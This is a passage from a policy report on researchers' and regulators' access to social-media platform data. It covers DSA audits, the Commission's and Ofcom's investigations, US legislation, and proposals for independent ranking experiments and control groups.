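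Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, set up a taskforce on data access under Katharine Dommett of the University of Sheffield and Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge. After a year of gathering evidence, it published its proposals for a more secure system of access in September 2026, when, according to Gardener, there was still time to influence policy. Boutopoulou, the lead author, argues that the matter is urgent because outsiders would struggle to establish whether Meta's protections for teenagers work without the company's data. Meta has agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar protections for teenagers in Britain.

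A British scheme might be narrower than the European one. The DSA explicitly covers elections and public debate. A study of whether ranking favours one party would be harder to describe as online safety research, unless ministers define the term broadly.

In the United States, researchers have no general right to platform data. Senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress passed neither version. The bill built on a proposal by Nathaniel Persily, the former co-chairman of Social Science One. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed researchers' proposals, and the Federal Trade Commission would have made companies comply. The bill would also have protected researchers who collected data themselves, provided they followed privacy rules. That protection could have helped New York University's Ad Observatory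 when Facebook suspended its researchers' accounts.

Any law requiring platforms to share data with researchers would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. California passed a law in 2022 that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California later agreed not to enforce them. A duty to share exposure logs, which record what a platform showed people, is easier to defend because it doesn't require the company to give an opinion on what counts as extremism. However, the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that choosing and ordering posts can be protected expression, and platforms would probably argue that forced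 disclosure burdens it.

A 2024 Minnesota law requires platforms to publish information about how they rank posts and about their larger product experiments. These disclosures could help outsiders learn which tests a company has run, but the law gives them no right to the data behind the results.

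## Mandatory audits and regulators' powers to inspect

Auditors and regulators, unlike researchers, do not have to apply for a platform's non-public data and wait for a decision. The DSA obliges every very large online platform to hire an auditor at least once a year, and it lets the European Commission demand documents, data and explanations. Auditors and the Commission have much better access than researchers, but neither seems to have published a measurement of how much extra reach a ranking algorithm gives to anything.

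### The yearly audit

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. Nineteen companies published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did most of the early audits.

Auditors check whether a platform has met its duties under the DSA and kept the promises it made in voluntary codes of conduct. Four articles matter most for ranking:

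- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and, where there are several options, to let users switch between them easily.
- Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling.
- Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year, including risks from the design of their algorithms.
- Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

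The audits expand to include the EU's code of conduct on disinformation with the 2025–2026 cycle, according to an article by KPMG staff in Compact. The code includes commitments on recommender systems, but each company decides which commitments to sign.

The platform has to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The Commission's detailed rules define a "test" to include measurements, experiments and checks of algorithms. An auditor could therefore open artificial accounts or ask for the results of every A/B test that changed the ranking.

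First-round auditors mostly used more traditional methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that they followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. Its five techniques all come from financial auditing: reading documents or samples of code, watching staff carry out a procedure, interviewing managers, seeking confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure independently.

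The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion on some point must explain why, in what the profession calls a disclaimer of opinion. Any opinion that isn't positive must come with recommendations, and the platform has a month to set out its response. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. But the European Commission requires X to carry out in full any recommendations from the separate audit of its plan for researchers' access to data.

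Platforms must publish the audit, their risk assessment and their response within three months of receiving the audit, but they can remove confidential material. The audit report that X (2025) published for the period to 30 June 2025 is 86 pages long and has an appendix listing the auditor's tests and their results. Not every platform publishes on time. KPMG (2026) left the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX out of its comparison of that year's audits because neither had published a report by December 2025.

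### Complying with the law while amplifying one side

A platform whose ranking raises one party's reach by 50% and its rival's by 10% might still explain its main parameters in its terms, offer an easy switch to a chronological feed, and publish a careful assessment of election risks with sensible measures to reduce them. An auditor could then properly give it positive opinions under all four articles. Another platform that treats the parties identically could fail because it hides the switch three menus deep.

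The audit could still lead to a measurement. An auditor might decide that a company cannot have assessed election risks diligently without comparing each party's reach in the ranked and chronological feeds, and ask to see that comparison. But the DSA and the Commission's rules require only that the evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leave auditors to use their professional judgement about how much is enough.

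The reports published in late 2026 have the same limit. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) warn that they do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. They found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with official EU guidelines, and that generative AI is discussed throughout the risk assessments. TikTok, for instance, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. It was unclear what share of its AI-generated videos this was, so a reader cannot tell how well the labelling works.

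### How auditors checked the recommender systems

*Beyond the Checkbox* gives the most detailed comparison of how auditors approached the algorithms. Solarova and colleagues read the first published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in total, and recorded how each auditor checked compliance with the same legal duties.

YouTube's auditor, EY, came closest to a behavioural test. It compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but it did not say by how much. If a viewer asked for less politics and the share of political videos fell from 20% to 19%, the setting would have had an influence but would hardly have given the viewer a meaningful choice. In this kind of audit, the company first states that it complies, and the auditor then checks the statement. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube*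 (2024) follows that order, putting management's own list of the duties it has met before EY's assurance report.

EY also audited Facebook and Instagram. It inspected the services and confirmed that users could easily find and change their preferred option at any time. The two reports were nearly identical, although the services and their users differ.

KPMG, which audited TikTok, was more candid. It said it could not determine whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period, because it did not have enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 had the same problem with Meta's emergency measures, but they had no legal right to the information. KPMG had that right, so either TikTok's records were inadequate or KPMG did not get them in a usable form.

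A stronger test of the option without profiling would not be difficult. An auditor could train one account on make-up videos and another on gaming videos, then turn profiling off for both. If the option works, make-up videos should take up about the same share of both feeds. If they still fill 40% of the first feed and 5% of the second, the app is probably still using what it learned about each account. None of the procedures that Solarova and colleagues quote includes this kind of comparison or involves reading the results of a platform's own ranking experiments.

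They also found that KPMG reached negative conclusions about TikTok where it admitted that it could not check something, while EY reached positive ones about YouTube and Meta despite much the same difficulties. A reader who compared only the opinions might conclude that TikTok had behaved worse, when its auditor may simply have demanded more evidence.

Four reports by two firms are too few to show how common this is. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. Because the researchers work on automated audits, they have an interest in finding fault with traditional ones. Still, outsiders cannot judge a check that auditors report as successful without publicly describing their method.

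### What outside tests found

*Beyond the Checkbox* cites an earlier outside audit that bears directly on the duty to explain recommendations, though the paper includes no tests of its own. The audit examined the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. Researchers used accounts that had never left a comment, and TikTok told them "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who checked only that the explanations were present and clearly written would have missed that many were false.

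A related team followed with a test of its own. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, examined advertising on TikTok, where the DSA forbids platforms to target advertisements at minors on the basis of profiling. In December 2025 they ran pairs of artificial accounts from Germany. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and the same interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. (The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because their software labelled its videos poorly.)

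Each account spent a day searching for its subject and watching, liking and saving relevant videos. It then used the "For You" feed for an hour a day for ten days. A vision-language model used three frames from each of the 7,095 videos shown to sort the commercial ones into three types. Formal advertisements are videos that TikTok is paid to show. Disclosed videos are promotions that their creators have labelled with TikTok's tool, and undisclosed videos look promotional but have no label. The DSA's ban covers only formal advertisements.

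The table shows how many commercial videos matched the account's interest, out of all those it received:

| Interest | Formal, adult | Formal, minor | Disclosed or undisclosed, adult | Disclosed or undisclosed, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 2 of 6 | 1 of 21 | 154 of 240 | 136 of 148 |
| Fitness | 58 of 301 | 0 of 0 | 214 of 233 | 40 of 45 |
| Gaming | 49 of 208 | 3 of 7 | 82 of 93 | 41 of 44 |

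Minors received far fewer formal advertisements than adults. The researchers found no consistent sign that TikTok had matched these advertisements to the minors' interests, and they conclude that TikTok complies with the ban. The evidence on targeting is thin because the three accounts received only 28 formal advertisements in total, but it is reassuring that two of the feeds contained almost none.

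The other commercial videos matched the minors' interests 92% of the time (217 of 237). To account for subjects that are common across TikTok, the researchers subtracted the rate at which minors with different interests saw the same subject. The difference for the beauty account was 86 percentage points (91.9% minus 5.6%). For formal advertisements shown to adults, whom the law allows TikTok to target, the difference was only 10 to 16 points.

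Formal advertisements made up 11% of the commercial videos that minors saw, so the ban did not cover the other 89%. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 promotional videos that were not formal advertisements. Yet DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a comparison of how auditors treated eight platforms popular with influencers, found that every auditor had judged its platform compliant with the duty to provide a labelling tool. The auditors were right about the law, since the duty is to offer the tool, and TikTok offers one. The outside test shows that this duty achieves little if hardly any creators use the tool.

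This is stronger evidence of a gap in the law than of any special effort to sell things to children. The accounts had liked and saved every beauty video they could find, so a feed that treats a lipstick promotion like any other beauty video would produce the same result. Solarova and colleagues did not report how often ordinary videos matched the accounts' interests, which would have shown whether TikTok pushed the commercial ones harder. Their "undisclosed" category also depends on how the videos look. Two human checkers agreed with the model on about nine videos in ten, but neither people nor software can tell from three frames whether a brand paid the teenager in the video.

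Outside tests can also expose simpler failures. The DSA requires very large platforms to keep a searchable public archive of advertisements. AI Forensics' *Snapchat's DSA Ad Transparency* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 test, Snapchat's archive was unavailable 99.7% of the time and could be searched only by the advertiser's name. After the nonprofit shared its findings, Snapchat's engineers began fixing the problems. An annual inspection could miss such a fault if the archive happened to work that day.

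Another weakness, exposed by court documents, is that the risk assessments auditors review can leave out companies' own research. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, compared the EU assessments of Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube with internal records from American lawsuits. The companies had studied the risks of features such as autoplay and notifications, but their public assessments focused much more on harmful content than on design. Auditors have the right to ask for those internal studies, so a thorough audit should reveal that they were left out.

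### Whether paid auditors go easy

An audit firm that depends on a platform's fees has a reason to avoid offending it. To limit this, the DSA bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The Commission also receives every report and can investigate for itself, so a firm that approves a platform shortly before the Commission fines that platform risks damaging its own reputation.

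Most audit opinions are favourable. According to KPMG, which is one of the auditors, 79% of opinions in the 2025 reports were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. The year before, the figures were 72%, 17% and 11%. Platforms may have fixed the faults found in the first round, as intended, or auditors may have become more lenient. The set of audited platforms had also changed, and the percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

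FTI Consulting gave X several negative opinions in its first audit, including some on systemic risks that the Commission was already investigating. This is the best evidence that auditors can be tough. EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish a different norm through an industry group, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG had declined to give an opinion on TikTok's general protection of minors because of an open Commission case. Auditors have good reason not to prejudge a legal decision, but if they give no opinion whenever the Commission opens a case, their audits will tell the public least about the most serious suspected violations.

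X then replaced FTI with BDO. Most platforms kept their auditors, as Google did with EY. X may have wanted a friendlier auditor, but companies also change auditors over price or workload. Whatever the reason, other audit firms will have noticed that the most critical auditor of the first round lost its client.

An auditor doesn't always lose its contract after giving a negative opinion. In the 2026 reports, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this argument. The case suggests that FTI is independent, but also that an audit has limited power, since Pornhub was still refusing a year after the first negative opinion.

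A conflict of interest is only one possible cause of a weak audit. DSA Observatory notes that most of these firms gained their experience in financial and sustainability reporting. An honest accountant may carefully confirm that a settings page exists without knowing whether the setting works. Having a public body choose and pay the auditors would reduce the conflict of interest but would not add the missing tests. Requiring auditors to run artificial accounts, or to recalculate the results of a sample of the platform's own experiments, would improve even an audit that the platform pays for.

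### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can investigate platforms itself, without relying on auditors. It can request information from a platform and fine the platform up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can order access to databases and algorithms, require explanations of how recommender systems work and how the company tests them, interview people who consent, and inspect premises. It can also appoint outside experts to help.

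In January 2025, the Commission used some of these powers on X. It requested internal documents about the recommender system and any recent changes to it, along with access to some of X's technical interfaces. It also ordered X to preserve documents about changes it made to the algorithm during the rest of that year. The preserved documents are something like the log of ranking changes that outside researchers have lacked, but X keeps them for the Commission, and neither the public nor other researchers can consult them.

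The Commission questioned TikTok in October 2024 about how it prevented manipulation of its service and about election risks that its recommender system might amplify. In December 2024 it opened formal proceedings against TikTok over those election risks, but its preliminary findings in 2026 have concerned addictive design, mental health and the protection of minors. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as infinite scroll and the personalised feed. The Commission said it based this view on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, answers to several information requests, published research and interviews with experts.

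On 6 November 2026 the European Commission turned to the "rabbit hole" effect. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the preliminary findings concern Articles 34 and 35. The Commission thinks TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender system might create or worsen these risks, and did not do enough to reduce them.

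These findings concern amplification more directly than any of the audit opinions above, but they are legal judgements. The Commission does not have to measure a risk to find that TikTok failed to study it. The findings are also preliminary, and TikTok can contest them before any final decision.

Outsiders can't yet check the evidence. A month after the February announcement, the Commission had published only a press release, and was expected to release the findings once it had removed confidential parts (Verfassungsblog (2026)). The press release did not name the articles that TikTok had allegedly breached. Companies need some confidentiality to defend themselves, and publishing internal data too early could damage a case. But the Commission, which has the best access to TikTok's data, announces its conclusions long before it publishes its reasons.

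The Commission has sometimes taken secrecy too far. When a journalist asked it to release X's 2023 risk assessment, it refused even to examine the report for possible disclosure. It presumed that release could harm X's commercial interests and its own investigation, and later added that it needed to protect the independent audit. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration (*Ombudswoman regrets Commission's handling of access request*, 2026). She had recommended in November 2025 that the Commission assess the report for release, but it had not done so. By the time of her decision in May 2026, the complaint was more than a year and a half old.

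### Ofcom's victory in the High Court

Britain does not require a yearly audit as the EU does, but the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand information from companies. Ofcom can require a company to let it watch remotely as an algorithm operates, or to run a test and show it the results. Senior managers can face prosecution if a company fails to comply with an information notice.

In October 2026, TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom's demands for data. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*, calls the case the first legal test of the new power to request data. The companies must supply "vast quantitative data" about how they moderate harmful content, including content that reaches children.

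The ruling makes it harder for a company to refuse a demand for data merely because of the amount requested, which matters because studying amplification takes a lot of data. But Ofcom asked about moderation, and figures on how many harmful posts a company removed, and how quickly, do not show how far its ranking had already spread them.

The companies must give the data to Ofcom, not the public, and British law restricts what Ofcom can disclose about a particular business. Ofcom can publish totals, research and enforcement decisions. Publishing a figure for each platform, such as the median number of views harmful posts received before removal, would identify no users and reveal few commercial secrets. Outside researchers could then compare it with data from their own artificial accounts and volunteers.

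## Proposals for independent experiments inside platforms

Ofcom can make a company run a test, but researchers have no such power in Britain, the EU or the United States. At best, they can ask for records of what a platform has already done, including past A/B tests, as they can under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

Researchers often can't separate cause from effect using records alone. Suppose an exposure log shows that the people who saw the most hostile posts in March felt 10 degrees colder towards the other party in April than the people who saw the fewest. The posts may have changed their feelings, but people who already disliked the other party would have received more hostile posts anyway, because the algorithm learns from what people click. Researchers can compare users of the same age, party and past activity, but the algorithm may have responded to a change of mood that none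 of those variables captures. Thorburn and colleagues therefore argue that outsiders need to run experiments on the platforms themselves.

### Six ways to reduce a company's control

The most ambitious proposal is a legal right for outsiders to commission A/B tests. In *How the DSA can enable a public science*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) asked the European Commission to include this right in its rules for vetted researchers. A panel would choose a limited number of tests, much as research funders choose projects. Each test would start in a simulation of the platform, move on to the company's own evaluators, and reach real users only if the earlier stages had gone well. The Commission adopted the researcher rules in 2025 without this right, although its rules for auditors mention experiments.

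Thorburn and colleagues sketch a similar law. A scientific body such as the US National Science Foundation would pick the experiments, research funders or the platforms would pay, and researchers would work with the company's engineers to run them. The main advantage over Meta's 2020 project is that the company could no longer refuse to test, for example, a ranking formula designed to calm people.

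A second proposal is a permanent control group, or holdout, with public results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of researchers and industry experts, would require platforms to run holdouts continuously, each for at least 12 months. Platforms would publish the aggregate results, and an independent auditor would check the work. The institute expects this to push companies towards feeds that satisfy people in the long run, since the public would otherwise learn that users in the holdout were happier. The institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors include some of the group's ideas, but EU law does not require the holdouts.

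These holdouts would exempt people from new design changes, so they would compare this year's ranking with last year's. If both versions gave a party 50% more reach than a chronological feed would, the holdout would show no difference. Measuring amplification requires a control group with a chronological feed. The institute dislikes such feeds because they reward spam-like posting, but they can still serve as a baseline.

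Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms because companies, unlike academics, don't preregister their experiments. A useful register of these changes would give each one's date, the countries it affected and the results of the test that preceded it. Defining "major" would be difficult. If the threshold were a 1% shift in a content category's share of views, a company could make ten unreported changes of 0.9% each and move the share by about 9%.

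Another option is an independent body that holds platform data or runs approved calculations on it. Ofcom has considered one for Britain. In the United States, Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced a new version of the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) in December 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. Like earlier versions, it would give researchers a way to obtain companies' data.

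Like its predecessors, the bill would also protect researchers who collect data themselves. In the U.S. Senate, Coons has separately drafted an amendment that would add such a safe harbour to a child-protection bill. Legal protection would not stop a company from redesigning its pages in ways that break researchers' tools.

Finally, a law could require platforms to let outside software re-order feeds. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can replace the app, the ranking or the moderation service without replacing the rest. A closed platform could offer something similar by sending its candidate posts to ranking software that the user has chosen. Unlike a browser extension, this could work on phones.

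The table shows who would hold each of the five points of control:

| Proposal | Question | Who gets which feed | Record of what users saw | Knowledge of changes | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to commission A/B tests | Outsiders | Outsiders specify, company carries out | Company | Company | Outsiders |
| Permanent control group | Fixed by the rules | Company, with an audit | Company, with an audit | Company | Required by law |
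| Register of changes | Company | Company | Company | Public | Company |
| Independent data body | Outsiders, if the company has no veto | Company | Company creates it, outsiders analyse it | Company | Outsiders |
| Legal protection for data collection | Outsiders | Mostly company | Outsiders, for volunteers only | Company | Outsiders |
| Outside ranking software | Outsiders | Outsiders, among users who agree | Shared | Outsiders know their own ranking but not how the company picks candidates | Outsiders |

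A register produces no measurements of its own, but it would make every other kind of study easier to interpret.

### A control group of 450,000 people

A very large online platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so one per cent of those users is at least 450,000 people. No law requires the following arrangement, but it relies mostly on methods that platforms and researchers already use.

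1. An independent body draws the groups. The company first commits to a list of adult users' account numbers, in scrambled form. The body then generates a random key and applies it to the list. The first 450,000 accounts get a reverse-chronological feed, and the next 450,000 keep the ranked feed as a comparison. The company can't steer particular people into either group because it fixes the list before it sees the key.
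2. The company logs exposure, because nobody else can record every screen. The body checks the log against recordings from 300 volunteers whose names the company does not know. If each volunteer records 500 posts, a log that omits 1% of views should produce about 1,500 mismatches.
3. The body computes the author-side amplification ratio on the company's servers, using published code, for every party in each national parliament.
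4. It publishes the results on a fixed day each month, whatever they are.

Suppose the ranked and chronological groups each have 450,000 people, and a party's legislators reach 54,000 (12%) of the ranked group and 45,000 (10%) of the chronological group in a month. Amplification is then 0.12 ÷ 0.10 − 1 = +20%, with a 95% interval from about +19% to +21%. In a country with 1% of the platform's users, each group would have only 4,500 people, and the same percentages would give an interval from about +7% to +35%. Drawing 5% of users in small countries, as the body could do, would narrow the interval to about +14% to +27%.

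A second team could submit its own code to be run on the same log and receive totals. It could use a different list of politicians and recalculate each party's combined reach, which outsiders could not do with the files Twitter released. To show that the log had not changed, the company would give the body a digital fingerprint of it each month, a short string of characters that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention protection against deleted logs as a possible future addition to existing research software. For a fuller replication, the second team could repeat the analysis on a new group drawn the following year.

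### What the control group would miss

On average, someone in the chronological group who follows 200 users would follow only two from the same group, so interference would still affect the results. The monthly ratio would measure how ranking distributes the posts people write now, but not what they would write if everyone had a chronological feed.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that researchers can avoid this interference only by assigning whole subnetworks to the same feed, and they knew of no experiment on social media that had done so. The independent body could try this by drawing 45 communities of 10,000 closely connected users instead of 450,000 scattered ones. The cost is precision, because people in the same community resemble one another:

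effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the size of each community, and ρ is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between communities. If ρ is only 0.01, the 450,000 people provide as much information as about 4,500 independent ones (450,000 ÷ 101). Even if everyone answered a survey, the experiment could reliably detect only attitude effects of at least about 0.06 standard deviations, roughly twice the average effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Some interference would also remain, because national politicians and newspapers would not write differently for 45 communities.

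### Consent and cost

Knott and colleagues consider explicit consent vital for tests that outsiders initiate. But only about 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw Meta's invitation in 2020 agreed to take part. At that rate, a platform with 45 million users would recruit about 600,000 people, fewer than the 900,000 needed for the two groups, and they would probably not be typical users. Meta asked people to answer surveys and share their data, so more people might agree to a simpler request.

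One compromise would be to tell everyone in the chronological group about the change and let them leave with one tap, but require explicit consent for surveys. The body would still count those who left as part of that group, so the results would be intention-to-treat effects. This compromise is easier to defend for a chronological feed, which many platforms already offer, than for an untested algorithm.

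The cost to the company would probably be modest. If 1% of users spent a fifth less time on a platform, as people with the chronological feed did on Facebook in 2020, total use would fall by 0.2%. A company that earned €1 billion a year from EU advertising might therefore lose about €2 million. It would also have to pay for the audit and the engineers' time. Outsiders who work without the company have to build everything themselves. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge wrote in *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* that everything had taken longer and cost more than planned.

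An alternative feed can make a network more enjoyable. According to Northwestern University, people in the Bluesky experiment whose feed limited the influence of extreme users said they enjoyed the network more after the election than people with the engagement-based feed did. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment lasted only two months.

### A pilot that left companies with a veto

The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand, has tested a way to study platforms' data without copying it. New Zealand and Microsoft funded the work, with Microsoft pledging $500,000 (RNZ, 2022). OpenMined, the nonprofit that had partnered with Twitter, supplied the software. According to a case study on the British government's website, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets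 with PySyft*, four outside researchers studied LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the French video site Dailymotion. This phase ended in November 2023.

The data stayed on the companies' servers. At Dailymotion, the researchers wrote their code on mock data with the same structure as the real data, then submitted it with an explanation of what they wanted to learn. The company reviewed the request and let the code run. LinkedIn also required differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals almost nothing about any one person. Each question used part of a "privacy budget", and a researcher who had used it all could ask no more questions.

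OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread content more evenly. Beers and Toner add that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. These findings are useful but descriptive, because the researchers analysed existing logs and did not assign anyone to a different feed. LinkedIn's dataset of about 70 million rows contained only the top-ranked post from each session, according to OpenDP, so researchers could not use it to study the effects of ranking further down the feed.

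The pilot is good evidence that privacy need not prevent outside research. It is much weaker evidence that companies will accept research they dislike, because the companies could refuse any question and they set the privacy budget. A very small budget can make the noise larger than the effect a researcher is looking for. Beers and Toner conclude that legislation should require companies to cooperate with important projects they would rather decline.

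Trade secrets are a weaker objection to experiments than to publishing code. As Knott and colleagues point out, an A/B test measures what an algorithm does without revealing how it works. A rival would learn little from the fact that a party's reach rose by 20%. *Better Feeds* also proposes that companies publish their ranking weights and the metrics they use to judge their product teams, which would reveal more to rivals.

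### People who get the worse feed

A control group can leave people without a protection that everyone else has. In 2021 TikTok developed a safeguard to stop its feed from showing users one harmful or distressing video after another. It withheld the safeguard from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to learn whether the safer feed reduced engagement. The test ran for up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's account of a confidential company document.

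The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, who died by suicide within a month of TikTok placing him in it. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that almost 10% broke its rules. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that the document describes the decision as a balance between safety and the ability to measure effects on daily use.

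New York's attorney general has added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok. In a court filing, the company confirmed that some users keep "the original experience" during its tests but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

Comparing users who had the safeguard with those who did not could show how well it worked, which one death cannot do. Two senators demanded those results in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026). They also asked for a list of every American test since 2019 in which TikTok had withheld a safety feature.

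The case shows a danger in the holdout rule in *Better Feeds*. The rule would exempt a group of users from design changes for at least a year, so without an exception for safety features it would require something close to TikTok's test. It should include that exception, exclude minors, and keep the group no larger than necessary. TikTok's review recommended reducing the control group to below 1% of users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026). Cutting it from 10% to 1% would have made the margin of error about three times as wide but still left 1.5 million people in the group.

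However, if safety features always go to everyone at once, nobody learns whether they work. A company could instead give a new safeguard to a random half of adults first and to everyone else a few weeks later. This would miss slow effects, but nobody would go without the safeguard for a year.

### Where the comparison with medical trials fails

Knott and colleagues take medical trials as their model. Researchers register a trial publicly, an ethics committee reviews it, patients consent, and the results become public. A monitoring board can also stop many trials early if one group is clearly doing worse. TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of potentially harmful videos, but according to the senators it did not disclose that millions of users would go without the protection. A public register could have alerted parents and researchers to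 this.

Drug companies accept trial registration rules largely because they need a regulator's approval to sell a drug, and because leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish trials that researchers failed to register in advance. A platform needs no approval to change its ranking and rarely wants to publish its tests, so a register would not have much force without a legal duty to use it. Platforms also run many more tests than drug companies do, and a register that listed every minor one would bury the important ones.

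Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a feed changes during an experiment, and one user's feed often affects other users. Platforms would therefore have to register changes to the algorithm as well as experiments.

### Companies that adjust and governments that interfere

A permanent control group would reduce the risk, raised by Bagchi and colleagues, that a company improves its algorithm only while researchers are studying it. The company would have to keep the improvements in place permanently, which would also benefit users.

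A company could still tailor its system to the published figures. If the independent body reported only on legislators, the company could even out their reach across parties while continuing to favour one side's activists, who may matter more. To prevent this, the body could add categories that it reveals only after the month has ended. The company could also make the chronological feed slow or full of duplicates to make the ranked feed look better by comparison. The volunteers' recordings would help to expose that.

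Governments could also misuse these powers. A minister who could commission experiments might ask which ranking change would most reduce the opposition's reach, or threaten a platform whose monthly figures embarrassed the governing party. Fixed measures and automatic publication offer some protection, because no official chooses what is measured or when the results appear. Commissioned tests are riskier, but a public list of every request and refusal would at least make interference easier to see.

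NetChoice, an American technology trade association, sued over Minnesota's transparency law, which covers product experiments, as it took effect in July 2025. The group said the law "weaponizes transparency" to push companies towards designs the state prefers, according to MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025). This objection is stronger against compulsory experiments, because they would change people's feeds, while publishing a test result does not. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a platform to re-order posts could violate the First Amendment, even for a temporary study that academics designed without government influence. They think direct mandates may be possible only outside the United States.

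Letting a scientific agency choose the experiments would reduce political influence but not remove it. The president appoints the director of the National Science Foundation, so an administration that disliked a line of research could block it there even if no platform objected.
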